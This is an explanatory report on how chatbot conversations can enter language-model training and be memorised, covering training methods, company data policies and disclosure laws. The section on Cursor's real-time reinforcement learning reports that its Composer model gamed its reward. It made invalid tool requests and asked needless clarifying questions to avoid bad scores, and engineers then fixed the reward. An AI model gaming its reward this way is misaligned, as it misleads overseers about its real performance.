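# Privacy and intellectual-property risks of training language models on user conversations: pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning compared

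## How can a conversation with a chatbot become training data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and coding assistants like GitHub Copilot. The companies behind these products record conversation data, which includes the prompts people type, the documents they upload, the model's replies, the edits people make, and signals such as a thumbs up or an accepted line of code. They use much of this data to improve their models but rarely say how.

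Much of what people tell chatbots is private. They ask about illnesses and divorces, and employees paste in source code and contracts. If a company trains a model on that text, a later user might be able to extract some of it. How likely that is depends on the kind of training. One procedure trains the model to reproduce the conversation's text, while another uses the conversation as a prompt for the model to answer or reduces it to a single number.

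In an invented example, an engineer pastes a 400-token memo (about 300 words) into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The memo contains a client's name, the price a supplier charges the engineer's firm, and an access key, a random string of characters that unlocks one of the firm's servers. The chatbot replies with a 60-token summary that mentions the client and the price but not the key, and the engineer clicks thumbs up.

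### Tokens, weights and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computations joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights. *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright by Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), explains how a model generates text. A program passes the prompt through the layers and gets a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" highest. The program picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

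Training on a text means adjusting the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise, over all the training texts, the sum

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where each term is the log-probability of one token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so a higher sum means a model more likely to write that exact text.

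Long passages are hard to reproduce because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. If a model gave each of the 400 tokens in the engineer's memo a probability of 0.9, its chance of writing the whole memo would be about 5 in 10¹⁹. At 0.999 per token, the chance would be 67%. A 20-token access key is much easier to reproduce, with a 12% chance at 0.9 per token.

### The order of training

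Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. A midtraining run on 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully, came next, followed by a shorter run on long documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

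Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the texts are now examples of prompts with good replies, about 2.3 million of them for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. Developers commonly score the model only on the replies. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, excludes, or masks, the users' turns, system instructions and tool output, which leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens as targets. The model still reads the masked text, which influences how the weights change, but it isn't trained to predict that text.

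Preference training and reinforcement learning (RL) come next. Preference training uses judgements about which answers are better. In RL, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human preferences; this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can also come from another language model acting as judge, or from a program that runs tests or checks an answer (RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The order varies. Ettinger and colleagues used fine-tuning, then direct preference learning, then RL, whereas Chang and colleagues followed fine-tuning with seven further stages and put RLHF last because its reward is the one a model can most easily game.

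Distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher, can happen at several points in this sequence. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model small enough for a home computer that learned from the larger Muse Spark both during and after pretraining. For the first 95% of pretraining, the student was trained only to match the teacher's probabilities. Later, Meta's engineers collected transcripts of Muse Spark at work and kept those that had earned high rewards. They also had the student write text while the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation.

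### Five routes for one conversation

The most direct way to train on a conversation is to have the model predict its text. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, that pretraining data is usually public and that users' prompts tend to be introduced later, during fine-tuning and RLHF. At any stage, training to predict text pushes the model to reproduce every target token exactly. If the whole conversation is a target, those tokens include the client's name, the price and the key. If the company masks the engineer's turn, only the 60-token summary remains a target, but it still contains the name and the price.

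In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, can write new answers to questions taken from conversations. The company discards the old summary, has the teacher write a new one from the same memo, and trains the student model on it. This is hard distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's wording. The memo's details become training targets only where the teacher repeats them, as when the new summary quotes the key.

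In soft distillation, the teacher and student are both given the memo, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, regardless of which token actually comes next in the memo. At the access key, the student therefore learns to spread probability over many possible characters if the teacher has never seen the key, but to put nearly all of it on the right character if the teacher memorised the key in its own training.

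The engineer's click can become training data by a third route, as a preference label. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, note that a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and implicitly rejects it by typing something else. They add that large providers often collect preference data continuously from users. Copying or sharing an answer can also signal a preference, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the absence of a copy as ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the answer or just not bothered to copy it.

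The user's next message is another signal, though a noisy one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of one million conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% expressed no explicit view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. After further filtering, they built 186,000 labelled examples and trained a reward model on them. The model takes in the conversation and the answer and outputs a score between 1 and 4. The memo and its key are in the input, but the model is trained only to predict the rating.

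Direct preference learning does without the reward model and trains the chatbot itself on pairs of answers. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training maximises

log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one; π is the model being trained and π₀ is a frozen copy made before this training began. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model responds. The objective trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. So if the engineer's summary is the preferred answer, its actual sentences, including the client's name and the price, are training targets again.

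A single thumbs up rates only one answer, so it doesn't provide a pair to compare. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of making pairs from *WildChat* conversations. For some requests, they sampled 64 new answers, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. When a user had asked for an improvement, they had a model revise its answer to match and paired the revision with the original.

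RL is the fourth route, and it keeps only the prompt. Pappu and colleagues note that RLHF discards the recorded answers because the training signal comes from scores on new ones. The model would read the memo and write, say, four summaries that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In the version of RL that Ettinger and colleagues used, each score is compared with the group's average, here 0.6, so training makes the first two summaries more likely and the last two less likely. Training reinforces a detail from the memo only if the model repeats it in a summary that scores well, which is quite plausible for the client's name and less so for a random key.

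The engineer's click can hardly serve as the reward directly, because it rated an earlier summary, not the one now being scored. Instead, a reward model learns from many such clicks and supplies the reward for RL. RLHF also usually includes an optional KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues, like several teams before them, left it out to allow larger changes.

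Finally, a company can draw statistics or synthetic examples from conversations without training on the originals. Jin and colleagues estimated, from 5,000 *WildChat* users, that 84.5% prefer a serious and formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. A developer could act on those figures without showing a model any chats, so the memo would only add one to a count and the model would have no text to reproduce. But the same researchers also had a model write a short description of each user's preferences from that user's history, which is much more specific to the individual. To make a synthetic example, a model writes a new memo of the same kind with a made-up client, price and key. Training on the new memo makes a model more likely to produce its text, including anything the rewriting failed to change.

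A single collection of conversations can be used in several of these ways. Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat users' prompts in three stages of training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with models writing all the answers. They used 83,054 prompts for fine-tuning, with answers from DeepSeek R1, and 40,701 for preference pairs, in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. They took another 7,129 prompts for reinforcement learning from a later, larger release of WildChat.

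### Memorisation, and four things people confuse with it

A model has memorised a training text when, because it trained on that text, it can reproduce it exactly or nearly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) describe this as the model giving the text an unusually high probability. High probability alone is not enough, because a fluent model also gives high probability to many sentences it has never seen. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a search for suitable prompts got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same search worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. They therefore propose comparing each suspected text with similar text that cannot have been in the training data. Pappu and colleagues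 used a control model that had not trained on the examples in question.

Regurgitation is the appearance of memorised text in a model's output, whether or not anyone sought it. Extraction is deliberately getting the model to output that text. It is regurgitation if a stranger asks the chatbot for a sample purchasing memo and receives the engineer's, and extraction if a competitor goes looking for the supplier's price and finds it. Cooper and Grimmelmann call memorisation a "back-end" phenomenon, a property of the model that exists before anyone types a prompt, and call regurgitation and extraction "front-end". The summary that the engineer received is neither regurgitation nor extraction, because the chatbot copied the price from the prompt.

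Most tests for memorisation look for exact or nearly exact wording, but Hartmann and colleagues stress that a model can also memorise a fact and express it in other words. Exact matching suits an access key, because a thief can use only the exact string. A paraphrase that reveals the supplier's price does the same damage as the original wording, and a search for the memo's own sentences would miss it.

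*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) explains that an attacker using membership inference must already have the candidate text and learns directly only whether it was in the training data. A competitor with a stolen copy of the memo could learn that someone had given it to the chatbot, which may be embarrassing, but would not obtain any new text from it. Extracting a text from a model proves that the text was in the training data, but a model can also train on a text without anyone being able to recover it, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out.

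Stored logs can be exposed even if no model ever trains on them. The company's servers hold the memo as ordinary text, so anyone who breaks in and copies the database can read all 400 tokens. *WildChat* is a published set of chat logs, collected from users who consented in return for free access to ChatGPT. It includes each user's country, state and scrambled internet address, and anyone can read it without using a trained model. Deleting a log does not change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

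## What do companies say they do with users' conversations?

Outsiders can't watch a company train its models, so most of what they know about how it uses conversations comes from privacy policies, help pages and settings menus. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared these documents for six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, the six hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

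The researchers, from Stanford University, started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find out which documents a new user sees. This gave them 28 documents, including six from OpenAI. They read these by hand, marking the passages about collecting, keeping and training on data, and a second reader checked each person's work. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law, which applies to all six companies. They recorded each practice as "yes", "no" or, if the documents didn't mention it or were ambiguous, "not specified". Their results describe what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

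King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thin. Amazon's privacy policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table has "not specified" for Amazon.

They found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats with no time limit. Google's default retention period was 18 months. Even the companies with a fixed period appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

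Four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but for three of them this is an inference. Google wrote that it trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't address the question, and the researchers assumed that a company that admits teenagers and makes no exception for them treats them like adults. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, which its table lists as not admitting minors. Microsoft admits minors but excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, while Anthropic bars minors without checking anyone's age.

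The companies differed most on de-identification, the removal of details that point to a person. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, from chats before training. OpenAI and Anthropic said they may use data in de-identified form, and the other three made no such commitment. King and colleagues also cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

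### Defaults and exceptions

Several companies have since changed their terms. The table below updates the comparison using newer documents where they exist, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the equivalent pages from Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and JetBrains. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and the default for Google, come from King and colleagues and are current as of May 2025. Those for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek come from a July 2025 comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025). A dash means the answer is unclear from these sources.

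| Company | Trains by default? | Exempt | Retention | Human review | Feedback clicks | Does an opt-out reach past data? | Training method named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, API | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, including to improve models | Whole conversation may be used, even after opt-out | No, new conversations only | Only "further training" |
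| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Work, Government, Education, API | 5 years if training is on, 30 days if off | Safety review of flagged chats | Whole conversation kept up to 5 years and may be used | Stored chats yes; training already under way no | General account of all stages |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Workspace, unless the customer permits it | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes, a subset | Used with the last 24 hours of chats, even after opt-out | No, future chats only | Reviewers suggest better answers |
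| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | – | No fixed limit | Yes, by contractors | – | No clear opt-out | – |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Signed-in users under 18 | Not indefinite | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | – | Indefinite | Possible | – | No opt-out specified | – |
| xAI, DeepSeek | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | Business, Enterprise | – | – | – | No, collection stops from then on | No |
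| Cursor | Only with Privacy Mode off | Anyone with Privacy Mode on | – | – | User reactions become rewards | – | Yes, RL |
| JetBrains | Only on non-commercial licences | Other licences, unless users agree | 1 year | – | – | No | No |

Companies generally train on consumers' conversations by default, but not on those of business customers. If the engineer from the earlier example pasted the purchasing memo into an employer's ChatGPT Enterprise account, OpenAI would not train on it unless the employer had agreed to share data. If the engineer used a personal account with the default settings, OpenAI might train on the memo.

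Anthropic changed its policy on training in 2025. Before then, it trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, except for chats they sent as feedback or that its systems flagged as unsafe. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, presents the new setting as giving users "the choice" to let the company use their data. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the window had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch therefore agreed to training. Users could postpone the decision until 28 September 2025, later extended to 8 October, after which they could not keep using Claude without choosing.

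Stanford University (2025) describes the same arrangement as training by default unless the user opts out. That description is more informative because users who left the pop-up's switch alone agreed to training, although Anthropic did show every user the option. Anthropic's own documents use both framings. Its policy on model training lists conversations where the user "has opted into" training, whereas its privacy policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, covers users' inputs and outputs "unless users opt out". The framing matters in practice because, as King and colleagues note, most people leave defaults alone. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which these researchers think plays on users' guilt.

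Companies may still use some conversations after a user turns training off. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. It also stores the entire conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or down, and may train on it. OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation when a user gives this kind of feedback, even if the user has opted out. Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

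So an engineer who had turned training off could still make the memo available for training by approving the summary. Anthropic and Google detach this feedback from the user's account, but the client's name stays in the memo.

Some exceptions apply only to particular products. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, regardless of the main setting. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate switch for additional context from the user's coding environment. Google's settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless it is copied directly into the conversation. If Claude read the memo through Drive, the raw file would stay out of training, but it could be used if the user pasted it into the chat.

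The companies offer temporary chats for people who don't want to keep track of exceptions. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic doesn't use its incognito chats to improve its models. If a user saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes a regular chat, subject to the usual training setting.

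### What happens to data a company has already used

Opting out mostly affects future training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, promises only that the company won't train on new conversations. According to MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data?*, opting out with Anthropic also keeps a user's earlier chats out of future training, but it doesn't affect training runs that have already started or models that the company has already released.

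Deletion has similar limits. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, because Google has disconnected it from the account and no longer treats it as part of the user's activity.

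JetBrains, a European company that makes programming tools, is unusually explicit about what happens to a model after its training data is deleted. In a notice of December 2025, the company says it keeps detailed coding data for one year after a user stops sharing and may train on the data during that year. After deleting the data, it may keep using any model already trained on it. JetBrains asks paying customers for permission before collecting such data, and an organisation's administrator has to enable sharing for employees. But for individuals on its non-commercial licence, collection is on by default.

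### GitHub and private code

GitHub hosts software projects, and its assistant, Copilot, suggests code while a programmer works. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on the interactions of people using Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data includes what users type, what Copilot suggests, snippets of code and the surrounding context. People who had opted out of data collection for product improvement kept that preference.

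GitHub also promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the files stored on its servers. But the code Copilot processes to make suggestions during a session counts as interaction data, even if the repository is private. Suppose the engineer's firm keeps its access key in a configuration file. If the engineer asked Copilot to fix a line in that file, Copilot could process the key as part of the context, and GitHub could then train on it after whatever filtering it applies.

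The protection therefore depends on which files Copilot reads. Over months of daily work, it could read a large part of a project. GitHub may also share the data with companies in its corporate group, including its owner Microsoft, for AI training, unless the user opts out. GitHub says it won't share inputs and outputs with outside model providers for their own training. Business and enterprise customers are exempt from the change.

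### Cursor's reinforcement learning from live use

Almost no company explains how it uses conversations to change a model's weights. The clearest exception is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, on customers' interactions with it.

Coding models usually learn by RL in simulated environments, where a program can run the model's code and score the result. The person giving the instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, and the model learns the wrong lessons from errors in the simulation. Cursor avoids part of this problem by training on real customers' interactions with its models. It first tried this method on Tab, its autocomplete feature, and then applied it to Composer.

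Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, the version of the model currently in use. Software in the editor records how people respond to it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights based on those rewards and runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to customers. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

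The speed keeps the training "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the same as the one that wrote the answers, or nearly so. Training on older answers would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. User reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The share of the model's edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error.

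The model also learned to score well without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

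Ordinary RLHF discards the recorded answers, whereas Cursor uses the customer's reaction to score the answer the customer saw, and training then makes that answer more or less likely. The difference matters for privacy because, if Composer copied an access key into a file and the programmer kept the edit, the update would push the model slightly towards writing the same key in the same situation. This would be one answer in a batch of billions of tokens, and it would take experiments to show whether its effect could ever add up to memorisation. Jackson and colleagues report no test of whether Composer reproduces customers' code. They are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would train on a narrower set of code and probably meet the same private names more often.

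According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, customers can opt out of this training by turning on Privacy Mode. Cursor's agreements with outside model providers also prohibit them from storing or training on these customers' data, except that a provider may keep prompts flagged for suspected abuse to investigate them. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on prompts, code snippets, editor actions and data from the customer's codebase. The overview doesn't specify whether Privacy Mode is on by default for new customers.

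### What disclosure laws require

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, has applied this requirement since 2 August 2025 to new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers have to fill in a standard template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies the requirement to every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, so a company can't leave out conversations just because it used them late in training.

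The template requires only what the European Commission calls "minimal information" about user data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must disclose whether it trained on interactions with any of its products, describe those products, and name the kinds of data involved, such as text or images. It does not have to disclose how much of the training data came from users. The developer reports only the total size of the data from all sources, as one of three very broad ranges. If it used distillation, it must name the teacher model if that model is on the EU market, and otherwise describe it. The Commission kept the requirements loose partly to protect developers' trade secrets.

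Many developers were slow to comply. Late in 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions that fell far short of the template. By mid-2026, Kieran Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the filings, had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. There were none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, though xAI later filed one for Grok 4.5. Maynard also found that the ranges given for training-data size barely distinguish the models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in the top range, above 10 trillion text tokens, but so is an open model with only three billion weights.

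Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a summary. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviewed the summaries companies had published. Anthropic had published one, but the researchers did not find the list of crawled websites that the template requires. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes models for which the lab could find no summary, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and several of Google's.

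California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the twelve items that developers must cover in a "high-level summary". They include the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information, how the developer cleaned it and when it was collected. None of the twelve specifically mentions users' conversations or requires developers to say which stage of training used them.

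OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. It lists information from users among the company's sources, alongside public data, data from partners and synthetic data, and puts the total size at trillions of tokens. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information. Anthropic's filing is more detailed, according to Goodwin, but it also gives only broad categories and names no datasets.

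Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that Google also filed on time and that the law sets no specific penalty for companies that don't. xAI sued California, arguing among other things that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to the training company AI CERTs.

### What companies still don't disclose

Readers can't tell from these documents which of the routes a given conversation takes. Anthropic's policy on model training is the broadest. It lists users' conversations among its sources of personal data, permits the use of that data at any stage from pretraining onwards, and allows the company to reuse it for later models. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it", which could mean predicting the text, learning from preferences or RL. Google says that human reviewers suggest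 better answers, which its models then learn from. That sounds like supervised fine-tuning or preference training, but Google doesn't name the method. For the engineer's memo, training could use anything from all 400 tokens as targets to a single score.

The companies also don't say how many times a model trains on the same conversation. Each pass over a text raises the probabilities of its tokens again, so the risk to a memo depends on how many times one model trains on it and whether the next model trains on it too. Anthropic says it may remove repeated passages when preparing data for pretraining, but gives no numbers for conversations.

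Outsiders also can't judge how well the filters work. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating chats from the user's ID and using tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". GitHub and JetBrains mention filters too. Google is a little more specific in *About personalization with Connected Apps*. It says that before training on interactions personalised with data from connected apps, it either reduces the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, except when dealing with abuse. None of these companies gives an error rate for its filters, and Google doesn't say how strong its differential privacy guarantee is.

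Even a perfect filter for personal information could miss much of what is confidential. In the memo, it should remove the client's name if the client is a person, but not the supplier's price, which isn't personal information. Microsoft's list of what it removes from chats likewise covers details that identify people and sensitive personal data, but not prices, contracts or source code.

None of these documents reports how often a model reproduces text from users' conversations, which is the measurement that would help most. Anthropic assures users that its models don't store text like a database or go back to the original data after training. That fairly describes how the program runs, but a model can still have memorised a passage in its weights. Anthropic's own policy implies this by explaining that removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce its training data.

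## How much does a model memorise of the text it is trained to predict?

Researchers have measured memorisation in many language models, but mostly in models trained on web pages, books and emails rather than users' conversations. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share the same objective, so they differ mainly in how much other text is in the training data and how many times the model is trained on each passage.

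### Why a model would store an access key

Developers usually write the training objective as a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The cross-entropy loss of a text is the average log-probability of its tokens, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

A model can lower its loss on most of the engineer's memo without memorising it. It learns from millions of other documents how business English works and where a price tends to appear in a sentence, and this knowledge helps equally with memos it has never seen. But it doesn't help with the access key. Suppose the key has 20 tokens, each a character drawn at random from a set of 64. Other text gives no clue to these characters, so a model that has stored nothing about the key can do no better than assign each one a probability of 1/64.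 That is a loss of 6 bits per token (using base-2 logarithms), or 120 bits for the key. If training raises the probability of each correct character to 0.9, the loss for the key falls to about 3 bits. The other 117 bits must now be in the weights, since the model has no other source for them.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation in terms of compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode it with the model's help. The paper counts as unintended memorisation only the bits saved beyond those saved by a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. By this measure, almost all the bits saved on a random key are unintended memorisation. The supplier's price is a less clear case, because a four-digit number carries at most about 13 bits and a model could produce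 it by luck.

### How researchers measure memorisation

The usual test is to give a model part of a training text and check whether it continues with the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the tokens that came before it in the training data. Researchers often prompt with 50 tokens (the prefix) and compare the output with the next 50 (the suffix). For the engineer's memo, these would be tokens 1 to 50 and tokens 51 to 100. Few attackers would have the first part of the memo, so the test shows what a model can reproduce under favourable conditions, not how often an ordinary user would see it.

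This test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the program picks the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but missed the next one, which was only the second most probable. When the program instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

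They therefore propose measuring p, the probability that the model produces the suffix in one try. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a model produces a particular suffix in one try is 0.001, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It takes about 2,300 tries to reach 90%. Researchers can find p by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the suffix's tokens, without running it thousands of times. Repeated tries matter most for secrets that someone can check, such as a phone number or a password, because one success is enough.

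Exact matching also misses a copy with one altered comma. Researchers can relax the test to accept any output within a set distance of the original, such as a few changed tokens. The number of acceptable outputs then grows very quickly, so calculating their combined probability takes a lot of computation.

The cleanest way to rule out lucky guesses is to train some models with the text and others without it, then compare how well they predict it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. Carlini and colleagues say that measuring it takes hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. They instead used GPT-2, which had trained on different data, as a control. It correctly completed about 6% of their test passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the dataset the passages came from completed 40%.

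Researchers can also plant made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and hold back similar ones for comparison. A measure called exposure shows how highly the model ranks a planted secret among alternatives it never saw. Because researchers choose how many copies to plant, they can study the effect of repetition, which is hard to separate from the effects of a text's other features in web data.

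All these tests give lower bounds on memorisation because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, they find only what known methods can reveal.

### What makes a model memorise more

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on an 825-gigabyte public collection of text called the Pile. Memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear. In the main sample, for example, each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

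Those shares are high because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with repeated text. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. They also concluded that models of this size rarely memorise text that appears only once.

Newer work confirms the effect of size but shows that other choices in training can outweigh it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds the same near-log-linear rise within families of open models, but rates differ widely between families, and OLMo 3 memorises less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. In a more extreme case, Carlini and colleagues had already found that OPT with 66 billion weights memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than GPT-Neo with 125 million. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile but had most duplicates removed, and the researchers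 couldn't tell whether careful cleaning or different data explained the gap.

Larger models may memorise more partly because they forget less. Training on other text erodes what a model has stored about a passage, and so does weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that this erosion is weaker in larger models.

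The most useful controlled experiment on repetition is *Hubble* by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, dialogues and test questions into the text for some of the training runs, choosing at random how many times each item appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the tokens.

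When the larger model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for it to supply a missing personal detail with almost 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The same number of copies had less effect in the run on 500 billion tokens, so memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. Models trained on many different paraphrases of the biographies could still supply the details. At high repetition, the larger model was more accurate from a name alone after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies.

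Timing also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. Inserting the texts only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run.

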